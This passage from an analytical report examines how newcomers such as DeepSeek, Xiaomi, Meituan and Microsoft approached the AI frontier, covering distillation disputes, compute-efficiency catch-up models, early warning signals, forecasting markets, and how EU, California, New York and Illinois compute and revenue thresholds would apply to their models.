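Days after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a White House official accused the company of large-scale distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed to a lack of evidence. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* records that China's commerce ministry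 rejected the accusation and called distillation widespread in both countries. By 30 September OpenAI was making the accusation itself, as Ruberry (2026) reported that day in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. The Decoder suggested that K3's weakness in cyber skills and mathematics might be a sign of distillation, but this is a weak inference because a model trained less on those skills would have the same weakness.

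American developers also borrow from Chinese labs. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) describes them building products on Chinese open models. The American start-up Thinking Machines pretrained its own model, Inkling, but used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin its post-training.

### Can a copy compete?

An entrant can make money with a model that is worse than the leader's. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, analyse a market with an incumbent and a competitor that distils from it. If the competitor buys *n* tokens of the incumbent's output, the quality of its model is:

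quality = *q*ₘₐₓ − *k* ÷ *n*ᵗ

Here *k* and *t* describe how efficiently it learns, and *t* is between 0 and 1. If *t* is 0.5, halving the distance to *q*ₘₐₓ takes four times as many tokens. Each user has a sensitivity to quality, *s*, and chooses the model with the highest value of *s* × quality − price, or no model if both values are negative.

Suppose the incumbent's model has a quality of 10 and a price of 5, and *s* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of all users buy the model. A competitor then offers a model with a quality of 6 at a price of 2. The incumbent loses half its customers to this inferior model and keeps only the 25% of users who care most about quality. The competitor gets 42% of all users, including 17% who had previously bought nothing, and many users are better off. A large enough fine would stop the distillation, but Sen and colleagues find that it could also leave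 the incumbent free to charge monopoly prices.

They assume that *q*ₘₐₓ is always below the incumbent's quality, so a competitor that only distils can never take the lead. Interconnects disputes the general claim that student models cannot surpass their teachers. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Interconnects attributes much of that lead to distillation inside the company. The assumption is reasonable for a company that only copies, but DeepSeek, Meituan and Xiaomi all did substantial research of their own, so this limit on quality doesn't apply to their models.

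### Access and performance effects

Newcomers also benefit when training gets cheaper for everyone, but so do the leaders. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this in two steps. Better chips turn each dollar into more operations, and better algorithms turn each operation into more performance:

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(dollars spent))

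The function *f*ₕ describes the hardware and *f*ₐ the algorithms. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. The developers with the largest budgets use this effect to reach new capabilities first.

The cost of training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar every two years, and that the compute needed by image-classification algorithms halved every nine months. Together, those rates would cut the cost about 160-fold in four years, close to the actual 200-fold drop.

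Whether a follower catches up depends mostly on spending. The rates in this example are assumptions chosen for simple arithmetic, not estimates. A leader spends ten times as much as a follower and doubles its spending every year, while efficiency triples every year for both. The leader's effective compute, meaning its spending multiplied by efficiency, therefore grows sixfold a year. The follower's lag is the time since the leader had as much effective compute as the follower has now:

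lag in years = ln(leader's spending ÷ follower's spending) ÷ ln 6

| Follower's spending | Lag now | Lag in three years | When it catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 15 months | 29 months | Never |
| Doubles every year | 15 months | 15 months | Never |
| Triples every year | 15 months | 7 months | After 5.7 years |

Even the follower whose spending stays the same has 27 times as much effective compute after three years, so it passes the leader's old level and can build things that were impossible before. It still falls further behind the leader in effective compute. Shared efficiency gains spread capabilities but don't close that gap.

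A follower can also catch up by finding a better method than the leader's. A method five times as efficient would cut the follower's lag from 15 months to less than 5. V3's low training cost gave DeepSeek this kind of advantage, but DeepSeek published its methods, so richer rivals could use them too. Leaders can widen the gap by keeping their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

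Followers also catch up where extra performance stops being useful. A model that reads handwritten digits with 99% accuracy is good enough for most purposes, so a richer rival gains little by improving on it. Language models may reach that point for routine customer service long before they reach it for scientific research. A newcomer could then match the leaders in the work its parent company needs while staying well behind them in general ability.

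### The case for a few dominant firms

Costs at the frontier have risen even as the cost of any given capability has fallen. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. If this continues, fewer companies will be able to pay. For example, if AI developers together earned $60 billion a year after the cost of running their models, and shared it equally, six could break even at a frontier cost of $10 billion a year each, but only two could at $30 billion.

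Control of chips is another reason firms from nearby industries can enter. Google, Amazon and Meta design their own accelerators, and their internal teams probably pay less for these chips than outsiders do. Chinese newcomers also face export controls, and the United States said on 16 November 2026 that it would tighten them.

Leaders can also choose not to release their best models. A developer can use an unreleased model to generate training data for its next one, while rivals cannot distil from it. Leaders may therefore be further ahead than tests of released models show. But a company that holds back its models for long gives up income it needs for training.

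The strongest objection is that many newcomers, including Nvidia and Xiaomi, can pay for their models with money from other businesses, so the models don't have to break even. They can stay in a market that would bankrupt an independent developer. They also make the market less profitable for others, as Axios pointed out when K3 put pressure on American laboratories' prices and raised doubts about spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. But subsidies last only while the parent company can afford them, and High-Flyer's profits were not enough to fund DeepSeek after 2025.

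Nor does the arrival of newcomers show that the industry will stay open. Television attracted many entrants and still became an oligopoly.

### Predictions and facts in 2026

The research on older industries is better at predicting which firms enter than which succeed. The chipmakers and cloud providers had language models before ChatGPT, while Meituan and Xiaomi started later and filled some of their gaps by buying a start-up or hiring from DeepSeek. But DeepSeek, an offshoot of a trading firm, came closer to the frontier in early 2025 than Nvidia, Amazon or Microsoft, whose businesses were much closer to AI. Microsoft's progress in late 2026 suggests that its resources eventually mattered.

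Pilz and colleagues' argument implies that many developers would pass GPT-4's level by 2026 while the largest investors stayed ahead. Both have happened. A phone maker, a delivery company and a university now have models far better than GPT-4, and DeepSeek V4 was still months behind the leaders. Spending is a weaker guide to how well any single model performs, since R1 and Grok 3 scored about the same with very different amounts of compute.

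If rising costs were already driving out all but a few firms, only a few companies should be carrying out the largest training runs, and other developers should be giving up or falling behind. The first is true, as only three companies carried out the largest known runs of 2025, but the second has not happened yet. Xiaomi, Meituan, Ubiquant and Nvidia all released stronger models in 2026, and by Epoch AI's measure the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones had grown by only about a month by early that year. That increase is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if the leaders' spending were growing faster than their followers'.

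## Signals and forecasts: what could be seen beforehand

Every newcomer that came close to the frontier gave some public sign beforehand, though outsiders would not always have known what it meant. This table shows how many months each kind of signal came before the newcomer's first competitive model, or the best candidate for it. "E" marks signals that were public in English, a plus sign means "at least", and a dash means no well-documented date.

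| Model (developer, date) | Hardware purchases | Technical papers | Hiring | Smaller or weaker models | Statements or filings | Unbranded test release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute, September 2023) | – | 3 E | – | 4 E | – | – |
| R1 (DeepSeek, January 2025) | 20; 5 E | 9+ E | 20 | 14 E | 21 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Max (Alibaba, January 2025) | Already had chips | 16 E | – | 17 E | 21 E | – |
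| Grok 3 (xAI, February 2025) | 7 E | – | 13+ E | 6+ E | 13+ E | – |
| LongCat-Flash (Meituan, September 2025) | – | – | 27 E | – | 27 E | – |
| MiMo-V2-Pro (Xiaomi, March 2026) | – | 9+ E | 31 | 31; 9+ E | 31 | 1 week, E |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia, June 2026) | Already had chips | 77+ E | – | 77+ E | 6 E | – |
| MAI-Base-2 (Microsoft, October 2026) | Already had chips | 60 E | 31 E | 80 E | 12 E | – |

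The earliest signals are the least useful. Microsoft published a large language model in 2020, but nobody could have predicted from it that the company would approach the frontier in late 2026. Xiaomi's Hunter Alpha came too late to help much, appearing only a week before the announcement and under a false name. Meituan's unbranded release of LongCat-2.0 gave two months' notice, but it also hid who had made the model.

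All of the eight developers except Meituan had already published a smaller or weaker model that English readers could find. However, an early model is a common signal, and hundreds of models have now been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP by developers that have not come near the frontier.

Several entries in the table also come from the same event as another entry, so anyone who treated them as separate evidence would have been too confident. Xiaomi's three 31s all come from one company update in August 2023, when, according to Tech Buzz China, Lei Jun also promised to invest more than 100 billion yuan in technology over five years. DeepSeek's two 20s come from one interview.

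### How much English readers could know about DeepSeek

High-Flyer announced its plans in Chinese, but some news reached English readers quickly. Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'*, written just after R1's release, cites an article from the English-language business news service Yicai Global, dated six days after the April 2023 announcement. Clark (2024), writing in *Import AI 372* that May, called DeepSeek-V2 "a really good model" and concluded from its paper that the team deeply understood the infrastructure needed for ambitious training runs.

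The clearest warning came in November 2024, two months before R1's release, when DeepSeek let the public try R1-Lite-Preview. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reported that the model rivalled OpenAI's o1-preview on two mathematics tests and that DeepSeek planned to release the full R1 openly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, published a translated interview with Liang on 27 November and an article titled "From Hedge Fund to Frontier Model Maker" on 9 December.

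Some people had known of Liang's plans for years and dismissed them. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (Ma, 2025) quotes a business partner who had heard Liang talk about a 10,000-chip cluster for training models. The partner discounted the plan because of who Liang was. "We didn't take him seriously," the partner told the *Financial Times*, adding that such a project had seemed possible only for giants like ByteDance and Alibaba.

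Researchers in China may have been slow to notice too. In *DeepSeek: The View from China* (2025), ChinaTalk says the country's AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the price war that DeepSeek's V2 model set off in May 2024. Perhaps competitors watched the company's prices while researchers paid little attention to its models.

When asked in the 2023 interview how to tell believers in AI from speculators, Liang said believers were more likely to buy chips in bulk or sign long cloud contracts than to rent for a short time. This is a sensible signal, since a large purchase costs far more than an announcement. But several companies that made such purchases still produced no lasting frontier model.

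### False alarms

Clark's May 2024 article compared V2 with several other open models, including DBRX from Databricks, an American company that stores and analyses other firms' data. At the time, Databricks looked at least as promising as DeepSeek. It had bought the AI start-up MosaicML for $1.3 billion in 2023, much as Meituan bought Light Years Beyond, and it trained DBRX on about 3,000 H100s. DBRX had 36 billion active parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice as much as V2 and about four-fifths as much as V3.

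Meta's Llama 3 overtook DBRX within a month. DeepSeek released V3 seven months after V2, but by the end of 2025 Databricks had not released a general model larger than DBRX. The table lists other organisations that showed similar signals.

| Organisation | Signals | Notable language model | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (AI start-up) | $1.3 billion raised in 2023, thousands of H100s, well-known founders | Inflection-2.5, March 2024 | Most of its staff left for Microsoft that month, and it turned to business software |
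| Stability AI (AI start-up) | Thousands of rented A100s, a famous image model, open language models from 2023 | StableLM 2, 2024 | Its founder, a former hedge-fund manager, resigned in March 2024, and it concentrated on images, video and audio |
| Databricks (data company) | A start-up purchase, 3,000 H100s, earlier open models from MosaicML | DBRX, March 2024 | By 2025 it was selling access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models |
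| Snowflake (data company) | A 480-billion-parameter open model and published training methods | Arctic, April 2024 | It turned to smaller models for search and database queries, and sold access to other companies' models |
| 01.AI (AI start-up) | Several open models, and a high rank on Chatbot Arena in 2024 | Yi-Lightning, October 2024 | It gave up training the largest models in early 2025 |

Only Databricks and Snowflake came from another industry. Both could earn money by offering customers other developers' models, which probably made it easier for them to stop. Snowflake also used much less compute than its model's size suggests. Arctic had 17 billion active parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a ninth as much as V3.

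Inflection is harder to classify. It said that Inflection-2.5 approached GPT-4's performance with 40% of the training compute. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than the 10²⁵ that Inflection had reported for its previous model. Epoch therefore assumes at least 10²⁵. By either figure, Inflection had trained a very large model and was near the frontier for a short time. It was right to predict that Inflection would get there but not that it would stay. Its early promise led to later work at Microsoft.

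In early 2023, Stability AI would have been an especially tempting pick for a forecaster trying to guess which newcomer would reach the frontier. Its founder came from a hedge fund, it had thousands of A100s, and it gave its models away. By the end of the year all of this was also true of High-Flyer, but Stability was far better known.

### Why successes alone mislead

Suppose that 100 companies own large clusters and five of them reach the frontier. A certain signal appears in four of those five and in 20 of the other 95. These numbers are invented for illustration. Anyone who studies only the successes will find the signal in 80% of them and may think it an excellent predictor. But 24 companies show it, and only four succeed:

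chance of success, given the signal = 4 ÷ (4 + 20) = 1/6, or about 17%

The signal is still useful because it raises the chance from 5% to 17%. A second, equally good and entirely independent signal would raise it to 43%. If both signals came from the same press interview, the second might not raise it any further.

The Jamestown Foundation argues that observers might have predicted DeepSeek's success from signs such as government recognition. The science ministry had named an affiliate, Hangzhou High-Flyer Technology, a national "high-tech enterprise" in 2020 and again in 2023. But according to a note in its article, 13,191 companies in Zhejiang province received that status in 2023. Hangzhou also recognised the affiliate as an innovative smaller company, along with 1,273 others. With so many companies on them, neither list would have helped anyone find DeepSeek without some other reason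 to look for it.

The article's dates for another sign conflict. It says DeepSeek's Beijing company was among thirty main drafters of a national data-security standard, citing a plan dated 21 March 2023, but by its own account the company did not exist until May. Someone may have added the company's name later, in which case observers could not have seen it as early as the plan's date implies.

Large chip purchases singled out far fewer companies at the time. By *Caijing*'s count, at most five Chinese companies had more than 10,000 GPUs in 2023, so an observer could have looked into each of them in a few days. The same threshold would work less well now because clusters of that size are no longer unusual, and it would have to keep rising as the industry grows.

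### Forecasts made before R1

Nobody appears to have published a probability that DeepSeek, or any other company from outside AI, would reach the frontier. Forecasting questions were mostly about China as a whole. The best record is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by…* (2024), a question on whether a Chinese model would reach the top three on Chatbot Arena. It opened on 7 October 2024, attracted 88 forecasters, and listed Alibaba, 01.AI and Zhipu as examples of Chinese developers.

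The crowd put the chance at 28% on 31 October 2024. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024) shows that it had fallen to 24% by about 23 November, even though DeepSeek previewed R1 that month. It was 30% on 23 January 2025, when R1 reached third place and settled the question.

The crowd changed its forecast surprisingly little, even though by the last day V3 had been out for four weeks and R1 for three days. Some forecasters may not have returned to update their answers. A forecast of 30% is not necessarily bad, since events with that probability should happen three times in ten.

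Other markets had similar blind spots:

- Kalshi's *Chinese LLM ranked in the top ten in 2024?* (2024) opened on 10 February 2024. It closed six days later because Alibaba's Qwen1.5 had met the condition. Whoever wrote the question had expected it to take most of a year to settle.
- Manifold's *Will China be competitive in the LLM race compared to OpenAI, Anthropic…* gave a 29% chance that a Chinese model would match a leading American developer's by the end of 2024. The odds date from July 2024 or later, because a comment mentions Llama 3.1. Traders discussed Qwen and Yi at length. One remarked that "quant ppl are good at data cleaning", possibly thinking of High-Flyer.
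- Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* offered seven named developers, including SenseTime at 2% and 01.AI at 1.1%. DeepSeek was not among them, and "Other" stood at 3%. The odds date from some time after March 2024.
- On 3 January 2025, eight days after V3's release, a Polymarket market on the month's top model had "Other" at 2% and Google's Gemini at 83%. Mousterou, who posted the odds, suggested that "Other" might contain future leaders such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

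The low odds on first place were reasonable, since R1 only reached third place overall that month. Manifold's *Will a Chinese AI developer announce a model rivaling o3 performance…* did name DeepSeek, and it put the chance that any Chinese developer would match OpenAI's o3 on one of six tests by February 2025 at 2%. R1 fell well short on those it reported, including by 17 points on the AIME mathematics exam. Traders were good at judging who would lead, but they had little reason to think about which unfamiliar company might come close, because few markets covered that question. Struct listed a market about DeepSeek alone, but it covered only the period from 23 January 2025, after R1 had come out.

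The investor Nathan Benaich came closest to predicting R1. In October 2024, his annual *State of AI Report* forecast that an open alternative to o1 would surpass it on a range of benchmarks within a year (Fortune, 2024). R1 did so three months later, but it led by less than a point on each of the three tests listed in State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, and o1 stayed ahead on others. The forecast was still impressive, though it gave no probability and didn't name a developer.

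Benaich was more generous in grading a later forecast, that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the Americans on a major leaderboard. The page about that forecast says that a win on a narrow task would not count, but *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) scores the forecast as correct because a Chinese laboratory topped "a major task leaderboard". The same edition describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It scores two of the previous year's predictions as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong, so even a well-informed annual forecast is not a dependable warning.

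### What analysts and governments expected

In June 2023, ten days after DeepSeek's founder gave his first interview, *Foreign Affairs* published *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* by Helen Toner and others. According to a summary by CSET, where Toner worked, the article argued that Chinese AI lagged behind and that Chinese language models relied heavily on American research. This was a fair description at the time, but it did not cover how quickly a new developer could catch up.

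Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, raised his estimate of China's position before R1 was released. In an earlier interview on his website, he put China two to three years behind. On 18 November 2024, according to The Harvard Crimson (2024), he told an audience at Harvard that the United States was falling behind. He was right to raise his estimate but raised it too far, as the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones ever since.

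*How Innovative Is China in AI?* (Omaar, 2024), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, looked most closely at individual companies. It named Zhipu, Baichuan, Moonshot, MiniMax and 01.AI as five start-ups central to Chinese generative AI. DeepSeek was not on that list, but the study included a Chinese-language leaderboard from June 2024 on which DeepSeek-V2 had appeared for the first time, scoring 76 against 81 for GPT-4o and 77 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

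Omaar noticed the result but did not treat DeepSeek as a leading start-up. That omission looked worse after R1 came out than it does now, because Zhipu and Moonshot, which Omaar chose for detailed case studies, were making some of the world's best open-weight models by 2026. Experts were good at recognising promising AI start-ups but had more trouble with a company that did not look like one.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made artificial general intelligence its first recommendation, urging Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop it first. The commission took Chinese competition seriously, but its recommendation included no estimate of the gap between the two countries and named no Chinese developer. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in December 2025 that the Pentagon, looking back, had told Congress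 that Chinese progress on language and reasoning models in 2024 had narrowed the gap. Officials may have known more in private, since the commission also received classified briefings.

Forecasts made since R1 still concern countries more than companies. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind US models in May 2025 and concluded that China was unlikely to take a lasting lead by 2030. In early June 2026, ClearMarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31* showed Polymarket traders giving a 12% chance of a Chinese model ranking first at the end of the year. Traders had bet only about $22,000 on the question, so that estimate could easily have been wrong.

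### Watching for unknown developers

Satellite images and electricity records can reveal the largest clusters. An H100-class chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The 100,000 chips xAI installed in Memphis would have needed roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. The 2,048 chips used to train DeepSeek-V3 would have needed about 3 megawatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary commercial data centre.

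These methods also work badly for developers that rent computing power. The Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon-180B in Amazon's cloud, so an image would have shown only an Amazon building. Microsoft's data centres are easy to find, but an image cannot show whether the chips inside are training MAI-Base-2 or serving customers.

Anyone checking chip sales records would have found High-Flyer much earlier. According to 于, it was one of the first companies in the Asia-Pacific region to get A100s, in 2021. The United States had not yet restricted their export, so officials would not have seen a licence application, but the sellers knew where thousands of chips had gone. Their records could not have shown that High-Flyer would later use the chips to develop language models. American sales records would also not have included Meituan's 50,000 Huawei chips.

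Without such records, outsiders have to guess. In November 2024 The Rundown AI estimated that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI repeated that number after R1's release, according to the newsletter Newcomer. Both claims may come from a guess by Dylan Patel, which was not limited to H100s. Estimates of spending also varied. SemiAnalysis said that DeepSeek's hardware had cost well over $500 million, while the Jamestown Foundation cites an industry figure of $1.6 billion for its servers.

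Leaderboards would have given a useful warning about DeepSeek. It appeared in Omaar's June 2024 table, and according to AI Archive's *The Whale*, an updated V2 became the highest-ranked open model on Chatbot Arena that July, six months before R1. Leaderboards would also have picked up xAI through Grok-2, but not Meituan before September 2025, because it had no public model to rank. Aramco's Metabrain has never appeared on a leaderboard.

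Estimates of training compute are even weaker for video models, which have no standard tests. Epoch AI had to base its estimates on which videos people preferred and what it knew about each developer's hardware. It could not rule out that Kling, a video generator from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A newcomer could therefore carry out a very large training run for video, and observers could not reliably estimate its size from a leaderboard.

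Company registers and job advertisements are easy to search. DeepSeek registered companies in Beijing and Hangzhou in May and June 2023, and High-Flyer's AI business took 2,000 square metres of research space in Beijing that November. By September 2024 DeepSeek was offering recruits access to a top GPU cluster. These signs would have helped someone already watching High-Flyer, but anyone else would have found them hard to pick out from those of thousands of other technology companies. Meituan's purchase of Light Years Beyond was easier to notice because a large listed company was buying a business that existed only to build large models.

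The names on research papers can also show a company's plans. The Hoover Institution later described DeepSeek as "an early-warning indicator" of how much talent matters. Luo Fuli's name was on a Xiaomi paper five months before MiMo-V2-Pro, so anyone tracking where DeepSeek's researchers went had reason to look at Xiaomi by October 2025. But hiring from a leading laboratory is a common signal, and Inflection made many such hires.

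## The text of the law: which newcomers it covers

AI laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois impose duties on any developer that crosses a threshold, whatever industry it came from. The thresholds are based mainly on training compute. The three states set theirs so high that xAI is the only newcomer known to have crossed it, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were below even the EU's lower threshold.

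None of these laws was binding on developers when R1 came out in January 2025. The EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will take effect in January 2027. Applying the laws to earlier models is therefore partly hypothetical, but it shows which kinds of newcomer the laws would miss.

### The European Union

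The EU's AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model basic duties, such as keeping documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The European Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so nearly every newcomer with a model on the European market has these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also address dangers that include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

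Under Article 51 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model can acquire that status in two ways. It may have "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception.

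Formally, the duty to notify depends on capabilities, so it also applies to a developer that matches the world's best models with little compute. But "most advanced" is very open to interpretation. R1 roughly equalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics but fell well behind it on obscure facts, so its provider could plausibly have argued either that R1 was among the most advanced models or that it wasn't.

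For unexpected newcomers, the Commission's power to designate models matters more. *Recital 113*, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes using this power for models that the Commission had not known about or whose provider had failed to notify it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, an annex to the Act, lists the number of parameters, training data, compute, benchmark results and reach. It presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Commission adds in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A model like R1 could therefore be designated with two-fifths of the threshold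 compute.

There is no well-known case of the Commission designating a model below 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. When the Commission announced in July 2026 that enforcement was about to begin, it mentioned neither a designation nor a list. The scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting, so its alerts could hardly have led to a designation by then.

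The Commission can also change the threshold. A speaker quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities were possible with less compute, and that the EU should adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with benchmarks.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, combines a compute threshold with a trigger based on the developer. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, so duties can start before the model is finished. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

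Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and send the state government summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

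Only large frontier developers face the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A smaller developer that trained an equally powerful model would still have duties under the law but would face no such penalty for ignoring them. Certain employees could, however, sue the developer if it punished them for reporting dangers.

California legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. According to an Assembly committee analysis, they raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions by regulation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates every year, but it cannot make them itself.

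The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, uses the same compute and revenue figures. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version the governor had signed three months earlier also covered models distilled from a frontier model, whatever their own training compute. That version's fuller duties applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total.

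DeepSeek's estimate of $5.576 million for V3 would have been just above the first of those amounts. But the distillation clause would probably not have covered V3 even if DeepSeek had distilled it from GPT-4. Early bill text from the New York State Senate required the original model to have used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute, and GPT-4 used about a fifth as many operations. The clause would also have been hard to enforce, since outsiders still disagree about whether Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from American models. New York dropped the clause in the amendment.

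The amended law adds a register of large frontier developers. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a statement naming their main owners and contacts and paid a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator will publish the names of developers that file. The register would help officials keep track of a newcomer only after it had crossed both thresholds.

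Illinois has a similar law with the same revenue test, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The California, New York and Illinois laws probably don't cover a newcomer that only fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. In the California and New York texts, compute from the earlier training counts towards the model's total, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the required amount. Cooley still advises companies that modify such models to check whether the law applies to them.

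### The unpublished federal framework

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, covers AI models based on their cyber capabilities rather than compute. It requires agencies to build a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".

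The rest is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies, and can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) listed which models it covered as unresolved in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

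A capability test suits newcomers like DeepSeek in principle, because it applies even to models that are cheap to train. But a company that does not know the threshold cannot check whether it has crossed it. Chinese developers also have little reason to give an American intelligence agency early access to their models. Officials can test an open-weight model without the developer's help, but only after its public release.

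### The newcomers' models against the compute thresholds

The table compares published figures and estimates for several newcomers' models with both thresholds. A value of 1 means a model is exactly at the threshold.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to the EU's 10²⁵ | Relative to the states' 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B (September 2023) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Metabrain (March 2024) | 1.1 × 10²⁵, very uncertain | 1.1 | 0.11 |
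| Nemotron-4 340B (June 2024) | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 35 | 3.5 |
| Pangu Ultra (April 2025) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| LongCat-Flash (September 2025) | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ before post-training | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.66 | 0.07 |
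| MAI-Base-2 (October 2026) | about 5 × 10²⁵ | about 5 | about 0.5 |

V3's training compute was a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the states' because its mixture-of-experts design activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. If all of them had been active, training would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the EU threshold. Nvidia's models show the same effect. Nemotron-4 340B is above the EU threshold, while the much better Nemotron 3 Ultra is below it.

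DeepSeek V4 probably crossed the EU threshold, although the rule of thumb puts its pretraining compute 3% below it. The EU counts cumulative compute, so post-training counts too. The missing 3 × 10²³ FLOP would take about 245,000 chip-hours at the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, which would cost about $490,000 at $2 an hour. Xiaomi reported spending $2.62 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. If DeepSeek spent a similar amount on V4, it would have crossed the threshold even if its chips ran at a quarter of V3's efficiency.

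Meituan's LongCat-2.0 exceeds the EU threshold only if Meituan trained it on more than about 35 trillion tokens. With 30 trillion it would be 14% below the threshold, and with 40 trillion 15% above. There is no reliable token count, so either is possible. To reach the states' threshold, Meituan would have needed nearly 350 trillion tokens, more than ten times what DeepSeek used for V4.

In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models were below California's threshold, even though US government tests had found them much easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models.

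### What the revenue test adds

California's $500 million revenue test affects newcomers differently from start-ups. Meituan's revenue was about 338 billion yuan ($46 billion) in 2024, nearly all of it unrelated to language models, and Amazon's was about $638 billion. Both are far above the threshold. Moonshot, which works only on AI, had annual recurring revenue of just over $200 million in May 2026. If Meituan and Moonshot had each trained an identical model above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, Meituan would probably have had the full duties and Moonshot only the lighter ones.

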